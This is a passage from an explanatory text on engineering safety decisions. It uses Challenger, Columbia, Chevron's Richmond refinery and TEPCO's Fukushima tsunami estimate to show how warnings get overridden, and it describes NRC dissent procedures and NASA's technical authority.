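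Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. Lund said he changed his mind because that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which they could not do. This reversal of the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was here, because doubt then leads to a launch instead of a delay. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, noted that it was impossible to prove the seals would fail anyway, since most of them might well have held.

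### The flights left off the chart

The engineers had better evidence than they presented. They and the managers discussed only the flights with damaged rings. The coldest, at 53°F, had the worst soot, but another at 75°F also had soot, so someone on the call objected that temperature made no clear difference. A chart of only the damaged flights cannot settle whether temperature mattered, because it doesn't show how often flights at each temperature escaped damage.

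Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had field-joint damage, compared with three of the 19 at 66°F or above. If temperature had no effect, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 250 times. The stronger leak test is another possible explanation, since all four cold flights came after NASA raised the pressure in the field joints. But among the 15 flights with the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage and only two of the 11 warmer ones did, which would happen by chance about once in 90 times. People chose the dividing line between cold and warm after seeing the data, so these odds somewhat overstate the evidence for a temperature effect.

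In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the record of the 23 flights to estimate the danger. They put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at at least 13% with the joints at 31°F, the commission's figure for Challenger, and at least 2% at 60°F. Waiting for a warmer day would therefore have removed most of the risk, though a 2% chance of losing a crew is still very high.

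Both estimates depend on assumptions, and the colder one also depends on extending a curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight. A standard logistic curve fitted to Simonoff's figures gives each of the six main field-joint rings an 82% chance of damage at 31°F, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 99%. Even with the full record, the engineers could not have proved that a joint would fail, but they could have shown that damage became more common in the cold and that nobody knew what would happen at 31°F. That would have been decisive for a team that had to prove the launch safe. It might not have persuaded Mulloy and Hardy that night, and they had no risk figure of their own to compare it with. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA's safety assessments of the shuttle as a whole were all qualitative.

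### Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam fell from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and the seven astronauts on board died.

The original design requirements allowed no debris to hit the shuttle, but foam had been hitting it since the first flight in 1981. Technicians repaired the heat shield after each landing, and managers gradually came to treat the strikes as a maintenance matter. In October 2002 a piece of foam from the same part of the tank dented one of the boosters. Managers chose not to classify this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required a formal resolution before the next launch. They asked for a study of the cause but launched two more missions, the second of them Columbia's,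 without waiting for the results.

When engineers saw film of the strike on Columbia, they wanted pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the official inquiry, identified three requests for images. Managers did not pursue them, partly because no one could show that the pictures were mandatory. As in 1986, the burden of proof was reversed, and engineers had to prove that the flight was in danger without the images that might have shown it. They had to rely on a computer model calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller than the piece that hit Columbia. Some managers also believed that nothing could be done for a damaged shuttle in orbit. The board later concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis, though very risky, might have been possible.

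The pattern seems to have recurred. NASA accepted foam strikes that its own design did not allow, explained them as a repair problem, and kept flying after a worse one. Vaughan recounts that a few days after the accident, the programme's manager held up a piece of foam and discounted it as a probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it." But the board's comparison with Challenger is not an independent test of her theory. *NASA Revisited* describes how she joined the board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report. The dated records are stronger evidence because they show what managers decided about the foam before anyone was looking for a parallel.

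### Cost, local habits or bad judgement

In 1997 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a broader explanation for this kind of drift. He pictured an organisation operating within three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and accidents. As managers push away from financial failure and employees push away from unacceptable workload, they move everyday practice towards the accident boundary, and they may not know where it lies until they cross it. If he is right, practice should drift faster when money or staff are short, and the changes should usually save effort.

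Much of the shuttle's history fits an explanation based on cost and schedule pressure. NASA rated Thiokol's bid last of four for design and development, but chose it because it was the cheapest. Vaughan describes a "culture of production" in which engineers had to meet deadlines to keep the agency's funding. But NASA did halt flights for problems it recognised as urgent, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. The stronger leak test, which made the damage more frequent, was also an attempt to make the joints safer. Cost and schedule pressure therefore helps explain why nobody stopped to redesign the joint, but not why it seemed to be working adequately.

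Scott Snook, a US Army officer, gave another account in his 2000 book *Friendly Fire*. The book is about an accident in April 1994, when two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Army helicopter crews, fighter pilots and the controllers in a radar aircraft had each adapted the written rules to suit their own work. For example, the helicopters used a different radio frequency and identification code from the fighters. Snook used the term "practical drift" for this slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Each group's habits caused little trouble until the groups suddenly had to work together and each assumed that the others were following the rules.

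Comparing what people did with the procedures of the time distinguishes practical drift from normalisation of deviance. Under practical drift, staff quietly stop following the written rule. Under normalisation, they can follow the procedure and use it to approve the deviation. Normalisation predominated at NASA. Vaughan first took Challenger for misconduct by calculating managers. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that she changed her mind after reading the original documents, because she found a decision process that NASA had consistently followed. Her account slightly overstates NASA's consistency, though, because its rules required Marshall to tell the next level of management about the 1985 launch constraint, and Marshall didn't.

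The simplest explanation, that a few managers made bad decisions, fits the final night better than the years before it. The commission took roughly this view of that night, concluding that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's comments had much effect on him, but Lund's testimony supports the commission. The earlier decisions are harder to blame on individuals, because different people later made similar ones about the foam, after the managers NASA held responsible for Challenger had been transferred or had retired early.

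People also disagree about how widely the organisation shared the belief that the rings were safe. Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the problem and its history. The commission found senior officials who had heard little or nothing about it, and the chief of the astronaut office called the joint "the secret seal". Some of those who knew most about the damage did not consider it normal. In October 1985 Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, began a report on the company's effort to fix the seals with the word "HELP!" The best explanation probably combines several of these accounts. Normalisation explains how the people who ran the reviews came to accept the damage, and Vaughan's idea of "structural secrecy" explains why their superiors, who depended on them for information, went along. Pressure from a customer better explains the reversal on the last night, which took half an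 hour, too fast for drift.

### Drift or an informed decision

Accepting an anomaly isn't always a mistake, and a programme that never accepted one would have to end at the first unexpected result. Designers sometimes set limits that are too strict, and experience can show that a part tolerates more wear than they expected.

One useful test is whether the limit came before or after the anomaly. Before the first flight, engineers could have written that a ring might erode up to a stated depth, that gas must never pass the first ring, and that a breach of either limit would stop launches until new tests explained it. Accepting damage within such a limit would have been an informed decision. A limit set after the anomaly deserves more suspicion, because the people choosing it already know which number will let them continue.

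A later limit can still be sound if it rests on new evidence about how the part fails, and if people say in advance what result would prove them wrong. The 0.090-inch limit partly met the first condition, since Thiokol had done calculations and tests. It failed the second in April 1985, when erosion on one ring far exceeded the limit and managers found a reason not to count that ring. Thiokol's analysts later lowered their estimate of the maximum erosion to 0.070 inches. The top-level review in July 1985 covered the ring that had failed to seal, but nobody pointed out that its erosion was more than twice the new estimate. Feynman compared relying on the safe return of earlier flights to Russian roulette. Those flights are the weakest kind of evidence for a limit, because they are only a short record without accidents.

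The engineers' limit of 53°F also does poorly on this test, because they proposed it the night before the launch, using the temperature of the coldest flight so far. But there was also an older limit. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, understood that the boosters were qualified for 40 to 90°F. He told the NASA managers that he could see why they questioned 53°F but not how they could accept anything below 40. Mulloy answered that the range referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because such a mass of fuel would hardly cool in several hours even at 100 below zero, while the seals would. The older limit had been set in advance, but it applied to the fuel's average temperature and so gave the seals almost no protection.

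### Seeing it before an accident

The most damaging objection to the idea is that people apply it only after accidents. As with precursors, investigators find the relaxed limits that led to an accident, such as the growing tolerance of boric acid at Davis-Besse, but seldom the ones that did no harm. Vaughan herself says that anomalies were normal on the shuttle, occurring on many parts and on every mission. Without studying the harmless cases too, nobody can tell whether a relaxed limit is a useful warning or an ordinary part of running complicated machinery.

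Vaughan has partly answered this with her 2021 book on air traffic control, which mostly succeeds. In a note in Vaughan (2024), she calls the book her "negative case". The comparison is useful, but one successful case cannot show how often relaxed limits lead to accidents, and air traffic control has since had its own failure in the collision near Reagan airport.

Columbia offers a slightly better test, because Vaughan had published her theory seven years earlier. Anyone at NASA could have used it to look for recurring anomalies that reviewers kept accepting. They would have found foam, but also many other things, and there is no record of anyone using the theory to single out foam. Even during the Columbia investigation, many people at NASA saw no parallel with Challenger.

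After Columbia, NASA set up an engineering and safety centre to review recurring anomalies that engineers had already judged harmless, going back to the start of the shuttle programme. A list of such anomalies could be used to test whether normalisation of deviance predicts failures. For each accepted anomaly, reviewers would record what the original design allowed, every later change to the limit, and the evidence behind each change. They would mark the cases where the limit had changed only because nothing had gone wrong, then count failures over the next five years. If the marked anomalies led to failures no more often than the rest, the theory would still describe well how some past accidents happened, but it would be of little use in predicting new ones.

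## Rejecting, deferring and letting a safety recommendation lapse

On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's managers overrode their engineers in front of people who could later testify. Many overrides are harder to trace. A manager can refuse a recommendation openly, but can also postpone it, adopt a weaker measure, ask for more study, or let it lapse without making a decision.

### Five kinds of override

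Suppose an engineer recommends replacing a corroded pipe.

| Kind | What happens | What the records show later |
|---|---|---|
| Open rejection | The manager says no | A refusal, usually with a name and a date |
| Deferral | The manager moves the job to the next shutdown | The old date and perhaps a new one |
| Weaker substitute | The manager has a sensor fitted to part of the pipe | A completed job |
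| Call for more study | The manager asks for another corrosion estimate before deciding | Work in progress |
| Silent lapse | Nobody takes charge of the recommendation | Often nothing after the recommendation itself |

Rejections and deferrals are the easiest to find, because somebody usually has to record them to take the job off the schedule. Substitutes, studies and lapses are harder to spot in a database. A substitute appears as finished work, with no sign that the engineer had asked for more. A study looks like diligence, which it sometimes is. When a recommendation lapses, there is no decision to find because nobody made one.

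Suppose a company's database lists 100 safety recommendations, with 5 rejected, 5 deferred, 15 under study and 75 complete. Its managers seem to have overridden one in ten. An auditor then reads the engineers' own reports and inspects the plant, and finds that 10 of the completed jobs are weaker substitutes for what the engineers recommended, none of the 15 studies has a deadline, and another 20 recommendations never reached the database. The managers have in effect overridden 55 of 120 recommendations, or nearly half. The auditor had to compare what the engineers had asked for with what had changed in the plant, which takes much longer than searching the database for refusals.

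### Chevron's Richmond refinery

CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) describes ten years of internal recommendations to inspect or replace a pipe at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The pipe burst on 6 August 2012, and a cloud of oil vapour engulfed 19 employees. Eighteen escaped before the vapour caught fire about two minutes later, and the other, a firefighter in protective clothing, got out through the flames. Six employees had minor injuries, and about 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

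Sulphur compounds in hot crude oil gradually thin steel pipes. Carbon steel containing less than 0.10% silicon can corrode this way up to 16 times faster than carbon steel containing more. Before the mid-1980s, manufacturers used varying amounts of silicon, so an old line can contain both kinds of steel, and nobody can tell them apart without testing. The 52-inch piece that burst contained 0.01% silicon, while the elbow next to it contained 0.16% and had thinned far less. Measuring a few spots on such a line therefore reveals little about the rest. The company has to measure every piece or replace the line with steel that contains more chromium.

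In 2002 an employee worked out that the line was running hotter than before and would corrode faster. The unit's inspector followed up and found corrosion in the piece that burst ten years later. The piece was not one of the regular measuring points, so company guidelines required the inspector to record the finding in a file of notes, not in the inspection database. The inspector recommended switching to better steel during the 2007 turnaround, the next planned shutdown for major maintenance.

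The turnaround planners openly rejected this. They judged requests against fixed criteria, using readings from the database. The readings for this line came from fittings that happened to be high in silicon, and according to them the pipe had years of life left. The planners did replace the part of the line beyond the pumps, where the readings supported replacement.

In February 2006 a team of specialists separately recommended a weaker substitute, experimental sensors that would monitor the whole line for thin pieces. The unit's manager approved them, but workers installed them on only a small part of the line, which did not include the 52-inch piece. The sensors then proved unreliable, and nobody measured every piece by hand instead.

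In September 2009 Chevron's central technical experts recommended measuring every piece of this type of pipe at all the company's refineries, and the Richmond line fell in their highest priority group. This recommendation largely lapsed. The refinery's reliability staff thought the work important but had no budget for it, and no senior manager was responsible for making sure it was done. The corporate specialist who was promoting it retired a year later, and the post stayed empty for four months. In March 2012 his successor visited Richmond and found the refinery was not following the recommendation. He told the inspection and reliability staff, but did not meet the managers who controlled the money.

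Before the 2011 turnaround, staff again asked for better steel, and a separate technical review also recommended it. The planners refused both requests. Under their criteria, a pipe now qualified only if it was likely to fail within five years, down from ten in 2007. During the shutdown, workers found that a 12-inch section of the same line was so thin that much of it needed immediate replacement. The 8-inch section stayed in service, although it was the same age, was made to the same specification and carried the same oil.

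Chevron deferred replacing the 8-inch section until 2016. Measurements suggested that before then it would thin to less than 0.14 inches, the company's trigger for a review. An engineer had calculated that one small piece near a pump needed to be only 0.036 inches thick to hold its own weight and load. The inspector thought the figure covered the whole section, and the two never met to discuss it. Chevron then used the figure to justify lowering the trigger to 0.10 inches.

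The planners had good reason to use strict criteria, because a turnaround is expensive and can fill up with work that could wait, and they applied those criteria consistently. But they mistakenly treated missing data as evidence that the pipe was sound. The CSB points out that under their rules, staff needed hard data to justify even inspections meant to collect it. Staff could have appealed to the unit's manager but never did, and the investigators could not tell whether an appeal would have worked. Chevron already knew of a remedy. The CSB noted in 2013 that the company had installed stainless steel in the same part of a nearly identical unit in El Segundo, California, in 2001.

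### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) originally designed its Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. In 2002 it raised the figure to 5.7 metres, and later to 6.1, using a Japan Society of Civil Engineers method that relied on historical records. In July 2002, a government research body warned that a magnitude-8 earthquake of the kind that causes large tsunamis could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. In 2006 the government revised its seismic guide, and the regulator asked operators to recheck their plants.

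TEPCO's civil engineers decided to follow the government's warning. In spring 2008 a contractor calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, while the main site stood at 10 metres, and the engineers began studying a breakwater and a seawall. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) uses trial testimony and prosecutors' records to describe what happened next.

Kazuhiko Yamashita, a manager above the engineers, told prosecutors that he felt "a strong sense of discomfort" with the figure and thought measures against such a wave would be unrealistic. His superior, Masao Yoshida, doubted that the academics' warning was solid enough to base a design on. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided that the company would ask the engineering society to study the warning and would keep the old design height until the society reported.

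The manager of the tsunami group, Makoto Takao, testified that he "lost heart". His subordinate Toshimichi Kaneto expected the study to confirm that a sizeable tsunami was possible, because he knew of no technical evidence against the government's view. He assumed TEPCO would build defences eventually. Their group manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as "buying time". In 2009 the engineers proposed a team from several departments to plan and carry out countermeasures. The company turned that down too, because it had decided the year before to ask for more study.

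A tsunami more than 15 metres high hit the plant on 11 March 2011, two years and seven months after Muto's decision. Several inquiries reported within the next four years, but according to Okuyama none described how managers had turned down the engineers. The details became public only through court proceedings from 2017 to 2019.

TEPCO argued in its defence that the estimate was too uncertain to act on. Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* quotes a spokesman who called it a trial analysis that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". The analysts got 15.7 metres by moving the source of an 1896 tsunami from further north to the sea off Fukushima. A second calculation, based on a tsunami in 869, gave more than 9 metres, but the researchers had not finalised their model. The regulator received some of TEPCO's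 results in 2009 and did not demand any construction.

These criticisms of the number are fair, but they do not show that the old figure of 6.1 metres was any safer. Even if the records off Fukushima had been complete for 400 years and contained no such tsunami, the rule of three would allow a rate of up to 0.75% a year, or about a 20% chance in 30 years. In its *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011), the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations similarly concluded that TEPCO should have taken specific measures despite the uncertainty. It reasoned that good evidence exists for only a few past tsunamis and that a very large one could disable many safeguards at once.

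TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) gives another reason for the company's hesitation. It says TEPCO's people had believed that if they announced a new risk, regulators and local communities would demand excessive measures and the reactors might have to shut for a long time. If so, managers were worried about a much larger cost than the price of a seawall.

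### What the courts decided

Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a review panel twice voted to put three former executives, including Muto, on trial. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019 because it doubted that the government's earthquake assessment was "objectively reliable", according to *News Watch*, the bulletin of the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. In March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro final. Newsday reports that, in the court's view, nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size. The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had already died.

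The civil courts disagreed about whether TEPCO's former executives were liable. Shareholders sued them on the company's behalf, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) recounts that the court found the same government assessment "scientifically credible". In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the order because it did not accept that the executives could have foreseen the tsunami. The shareholders said they would appeal. In IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*, their lawyer Hiroyuki Kawai objects that nobody can predict earthquakes and tsunamis even today, so by this reasoning nobody could ever be liable for neglecting them. In separate cases, the Supreme Court had ruled in June 2022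 that the state was not liable to the victims.

By the end of June 2025, the former executives had lost only the shareholders' first trial, and the High Court had reversed that ruling. But the judges were deciding whether particular people should be punished or pay damages, which reasonably requires more than a worrying estimate, while a company can decide to build a seawall on much weaker evidence.

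### When refusing is reasonable

A precaution is worth taking if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let p be the chance that the hazard is real and will cause the loss, e the share of the loss that the action would prevent, L the size of the loss and C the cost of acting. The rule is to act if:

p × e × L > C

L should include deaths and harm to neighbours as well as the company's own costs. C should include lost production and any danger the work creates, such as the risk of restarting a unit.

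Dividing both sides by e × L gives the lowest p that justifies acting. Suppose an action costs $10 million and would prevent 80% of a $5 billion loss. The threshold is 10 / (0.8 × 5,000), or 0.25%. If p is below that, the manager is right to refuse, even if the engineer's concern is genuine.

If p is 1%, the action prevents an expected loss of $40 million for $10 million, so it is well worth taking. But 99 times in 100, no accident would have happened without it. A manager who approved a hundred unrelated actions like this would spend $1 billion, and on average only one would prevent an accident. A manager who refused all hundred would have a better than one in three chance of never seeing an accident, and would then look like the better manager.

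Chevron's inspection after the fire is a smaller example of the same thing. The company measured 4,600 vulnerable pieces of pipe in the crude unit and found four that were corroding faster than their neighbours. The other 99.9% gave no cause for concern. If each measurement cost $1,000 (an invented figure), finding those four cost $4.6 million. Even if only one in ten of them would have burst, the inspection was worth doing as long as a burst costs more than $11.5 million.

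The rule can also be applied to a request for more study. If the 1% hazard is spread evenly over ten years, running the plant without the precaution during a two-year study adds 0.2% × 0.8 × $5 billion, or $8 million, of expected loss. At best the study saves the $10 million that the precaution would have cost, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than about $2 million and is almost certain to settle the question. A three-year study is worse than acting at once. Temporary protection that halved the risk would cut the expected loss over two years to $4 million, so deferral is often reasonable with interim protection when it wouldn't be without it. A study also saves little if the people who know the subject best expect it to confirm the hazard, as Kaneto did.

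The 13.3 trillion yen that the District Court awarded over Fukushima is a rough value for L, though nobody at TEPCO had that figure in 2008. If defences had cost 100 billion yen (another invented figure) and prevented 80% of the loss, the threshold would have been about 0.9%. A sceptical manager might have thought that the government's warning had only a 20% chance of being right and that, if it was right, such a tsunami had a 5% chance of striking during the plant's remaining life. Multiplying the two gives a p of 1%, which is just above the threshold for acting.

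The least certain value in that sum is e, because the 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0, well above the one in the warning, and a seawall approved in 2008 might not have been finished or high enough. The case for cheaper measures is stronger. Taipei Times (2025) reports that the shareholders said TEPCO should have put an emergency power source on higher ground. At a cost of 2 billion yen, and with only a 50% chance of preventing the loss, this would have been worthwhile for any p above 0.03%.

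### Judging a refusal by its record

Most refusals end without an accident whether or not they were sensible, so the outcome is usually a poor guide to the quality of the decision. Suppose half of a company's refusals are careful, each with a 0.1% chance of leading to an accident, and half are careless, each with a 2% chance. If a refusal leads to an accident, there is a 95% chance that it was careless. If it doesn't, the chance is still 49.5%, barely below the original 50%. A company that reviews refusals only after accidents will therefore leave nearly all of its careless ones unexamined.

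A reviewer can instead read what the manager wrote at the time. Some laws require managers to record their grounds for refusing. A useful record gives rough values for p, e, L and C with the evidence for each, describes any interim protection, and names a date or finding that would reopen the question. With such a record, a reviewer can find a bad refusal while there is still time to reverse it. At Richmond, anyone who had asked where the thickness readings came from could have learned that they covered only some of the pieces, before one burst. At TEPCO, Yamashita objected to the difficulty of acting, while Yoshida questioned the strength of the warning. Either could have been a good reason, but neither man compared the two in his statement.

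### Disputed probabilities

Engineers and managers will often disagree about p, but the disagreement doesn't always matter. With a threshold of 0.25%, an engineer who says 5% and a manager who says 0.5% should both want to act. If the manager says 0.05%, they need evidence to show which estimate is closer, and measuring the pipe may be far cheaper than replacing it.

Very small probabilities are more troublesome because few people can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01% by judgement alone, and if L is large enough, the rule will support almost any precaution against almost any imagined accident. So p should rest on evidence that people can count or check, such as the failure rate of similar parts or the upper limit implied by a record with no failures. Where no such evidence exists, p should be entered as a range, not as zero. If that range straddles the threshold, it supports taking cheap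 measures and running quick tests.

### Advisers who don't pay for delay

An engineer who would be blamed for missing a hazard, but never for a needless shutdown, has an incentive to recommend action too often. If she recommends it whenever p is above 0.01%, her threshold is 25 times too low. Managers will soon learn to discount her recommendations, and will be more likely to refuse her when she is right.

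Managers have the opposite bias, because they answer for the cost of acting while much of the loss from an accident falls on other people. The Richmond fire sent thousands of neighbours to doctors, and more than 110,000 people had to leave their homes around Fukushima. Personal liability could correct some of this bias, but after the 2025 rulings in Japan it looks like a weak incentive there. In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, Hamabe asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely but extremely damaging. Too much liability would push them to approve every precaution, whatever it cost.

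The two biases can't be relied on to cancel out. It would help to make engineers estimate p and C themselves and rank their requests within a fixed budget, so that they have to give up one precaution to get another. Their estimates can also be tested against findings that are more common than accidents. If an engineer gives each of 50 pipes a 20% chance of being too thin, inspectors should find about ten thin pipes. The company should lower her next estimate if they find one and raise it if they find 25.

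### Adding up the refusals

Managers can sensibly refuse forty recommendations and still leave a plant in a dangerous state. Suppose each recommendation concerns a separate hazard with a 0.2% chance of being real, just below the threshold. The chance that at least one of the forty is real is 7.7%. If the hazards are independent, this total does not prove any single refusal wrong, but a board that saw it might not accept a 7.7% chance of a $5 billion loss.

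The hazards are often not independent, because managers who refuse one recommendation assume that the other safeguards work. If an accident needs both a relief valve and an alarm to fail when called on, and each fails one time in a hundred, both fail together one time in 10,000. Postponing the valve's maintenance until the valve fails one time in ten raises that to one in 1,000. Postponing the alarm's maintenance until it also fails one time in ten raises it to one in 100. The second deferral adds ten times as much risk as the first, although the two requests would look identical on paper.

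Chevron's managers had a dashboard that could have kept such a total. It showed them 26 safety indicators every week, including overdue inspections and overdue recommendations from hazard reviews, and their performance reviews depended partly on the results. It did not track the technical experts' recommendations. A request that the planners had refused would also have had no due date, so it could not have become overdue. After the fire, the CSB asked Chevron for an auditable process for handling turnaround requests, with a right to further review when planners deny or defer an inspection recommendation. In June 2016 Chevron reported that Richmond and El Segundo had adopted a process for tracking these items.

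Reviewing refused requests together can also change the decision, because they often share a cost. In the example of the forty refusals, each action costs $10 million and prevents an expected loss of $8 million, so refusing each one is right when it is considered alone. But if $6 million of each cost is for shutting down the plant, and one shutdown would serve for all forty actions, doing them together would cost $166 million and prevent an expected loss of $320 million.

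## Formal dissent and independent technical review

Formal dissent means recording an objection to a technical decision, which someone other than the decision-maker must then review. On the last call before Challenger's launch, by contrast, an objector would have been appealing to the same managers who had just overruled the engineers.

The NRC has two such channels for its own staff. An inspector who thinks the agency is being too lenient with a plant can use one while colleagues are drafting the decision and the other once it is official.

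### Objecting to a draft

A non-concurrence is an objection to an unsigned document, such as a draft inspection report. Under the NRC's management directive (NRC, 2020), the employee must normally first try to settle the matter by talking to the people responsible. If that fails, anyone who wrote, contributed to or formally reviewed the draft can file a form giving their reasons and proposing an alternative. They also say whether they want a written answer and whether they want the form published.

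The employee's supervisor comments on the form and can join the objection. The senior manager above the person due to sign the document then takes charge and appoints a coordinator, who agrees a summary of the dispute with the objector and drafts a written answer if the objector asked for one. Everyone else who has to approve the document sees the completed form and may withdraw their approval.

The NRC normally holds the document until the senior manager has signed the non-concurrence form, so a non-concurrence can delay a decision but not block it. If the objector is eventually satisfied, the final document does not mention the objection, though the NRC keeps the form.

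### Challenging a settled position

A differing professional opinion challenges a position the NRC has already adopted. Under the agency's rules (NRC, 2023), the employee describes the position, the safety significance of the disagreement and what could happen if the agency does not change its position. Contractors can also file one.

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a panel of normally three people reviews an employee's formal objection. The objector can suggest names, and one member should come from that list. The chair is a senior official, normally from another office. No member should have authority over the objector, and if possible none should have helped form the disputed position. The panel interviews people, reads the records and writes a report, but its conclusions are not binding. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision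 and must explain it in writing. Under the 2023 rules, an employee who still disagreed could appeal to the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff official.

Managers also decide whether to publish the file. They ask the objector's preference but need not follow it. Meanwhile, the objector still has to carry out work based on the decision.

### An earthquake dispute at Diablo Canyon

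Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. In 2008 scientists identified the Shoreline fault, which runs about 600 metres from the reactors. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, later calculated that this fault and two others nearby could shake the site at 0.6 to 0.7 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity. The plant's licence required safety equipment to survive 0.4 g.

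The NRC answered that engineers had already checked the plant against 0.75 g because of a larger fault further offshore. Peck replied that this check used more lenient assumptions and did not replace the requirement in the licence. In his view, the safety equipment did not legally count as operable until the company had redone its analysis or the NRC had changed the licence.

He first objected through a non-concurrence on an inspection report, and in July 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion. The head of the NRC's reactor office ruled against him in May 2014. He appealed, and in September the executive director rejected the appeal, finding no immediate or significant safety concern. The plant kept running throughout the process. After rejecting the appeal, the NRC published the file, which the Associated Press had already reported on in August.

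The NRC's technical argument was reasonable, since 0.75 g is more than any of the three faults was expected to produce. But Peck was mainly asking whether the plant met its licence, and a plant can be safe enough without meeting its licence. Publication let outsiders judge both arguments. The procedure was much less useful as protection, because if Peck had been right, the reactors would have run for another 14 months with equipment that might not survive an earthquake.

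### Faster answers from March 2026

On 6 March 2026 the NRC introduced much shorter target times for both channels, which together handle about ten or fewer cases a year. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives the targets in business days.

| Channel | Before | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 (historical average) | 11–15 |
| Differing professional opinion | 135 (target, not always met) | 11–21 |

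The old target of 135 days allowed 30 for screening, informal talks and choosing a panel, 75 for the panel's report, and 30 for the decision. The NRC now wants the whole process to take less than a third of the 75 days it used to allow for the panel's report.

Reviewers are to work on a case full-time instead of fitting it around their other duties, and the NRC will check whether it has already dealt with the same issue. A new screening tool ranks cases by safety significance, and the more significant ones get more resources. The NRC's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025) describes an earlier version of the plan, with targets of 20 and 30 days. In that version, low-significance cases are recorded and closed with no further action, medium-significance cases get a further review, and high-significance cases go to other NRC procedures for urgent problems.

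Mike King, the executive director, told Nuclear News that the agency had been slow and that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". Congress had also used the ADVANCE Act to ask for the change. Some former NRC officials made similar complaints at a workshop described in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025), written for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes new reactors. They said some cases took years, although some objectors only wanted the agency to record their view. They also strongly defended the channels, and one former branch chief said that many significant concerns might otherwise have gone unaddressed.

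Speed can also help the objector, because an answer within a month is more useful than a better one after the reactor has run for another year. The new process took an average of 7.5 days in two trials, both non-concurrences, but two cases are weak evidence of how it will handle a hard one.

The screening is more worrying than the deadline because the two sides often disagree about the very thing it measures. At Davis-Besse in late 2001, an objection about boric acid would have looked minor if managers had ranked it by the NRC's risk estimate, which covered only cracked nozzles. There are so few cases that someone from outside the responsible office could check all those that managers want to close because they ranked low.

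The 2025 plan also abolished appeals. Since 2008, staff had filed 63 differing professional opinions and appealed 25 of the decisions, and only one appeal had changed the outcome. The NRC concluded that appeals were not worth the effort. But staff filed only about three appeals every two years, so abolishing them saves little work. Appeals were also the only stage decided by someone above the office whose position was disputed. The low reversal rate may mean that the first decisions were good, or that executive directors were reluctant to overrule their office heads.

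There are also concerns about the reviewers themselves. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior experts, and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. That leaves fewer people who can judge an unusual technical objection in three weeks. The agency's independence is also in doubt. President Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, after Hanson had spoken about its importance. At a meeting that summer, an Energy Department official told colleagues, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do", as ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports. Neither fact proves that a manager has dismissed a sound objection, but managers who fear for their jobs are less likely to judge objections fairly.

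The 2026 inspection cuts drew a non-concurrence over the new test for minor findings. The commissioners received it with management's answer, but King listed both as non-public, so outsiders cannot compare the arguments as they could in Peck's case. In September two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the NRC to provide within 15 days every non-concurrence and differing opinion on its current reforms, with management's replies. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published their letter.

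### NASA's second chain of command

The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended that a group of engineers have the power to refuse exceptions to technical requirements, with a budget the shuttle programme did not control. NASA's present system of technical authority grew out of that recommendation. Programme managers are responsible for cost, schedule and performance. A separate chain of engineers, safety officers and medical officers is responsible for technical standards, and the programmes it checks do not fund it. Members of this chain must agree to any exception to a requirement they own. If a decision leaves a risk to human life, they must agree that the risk is acceptable, the manager must accept it, and the people taking it must consent.

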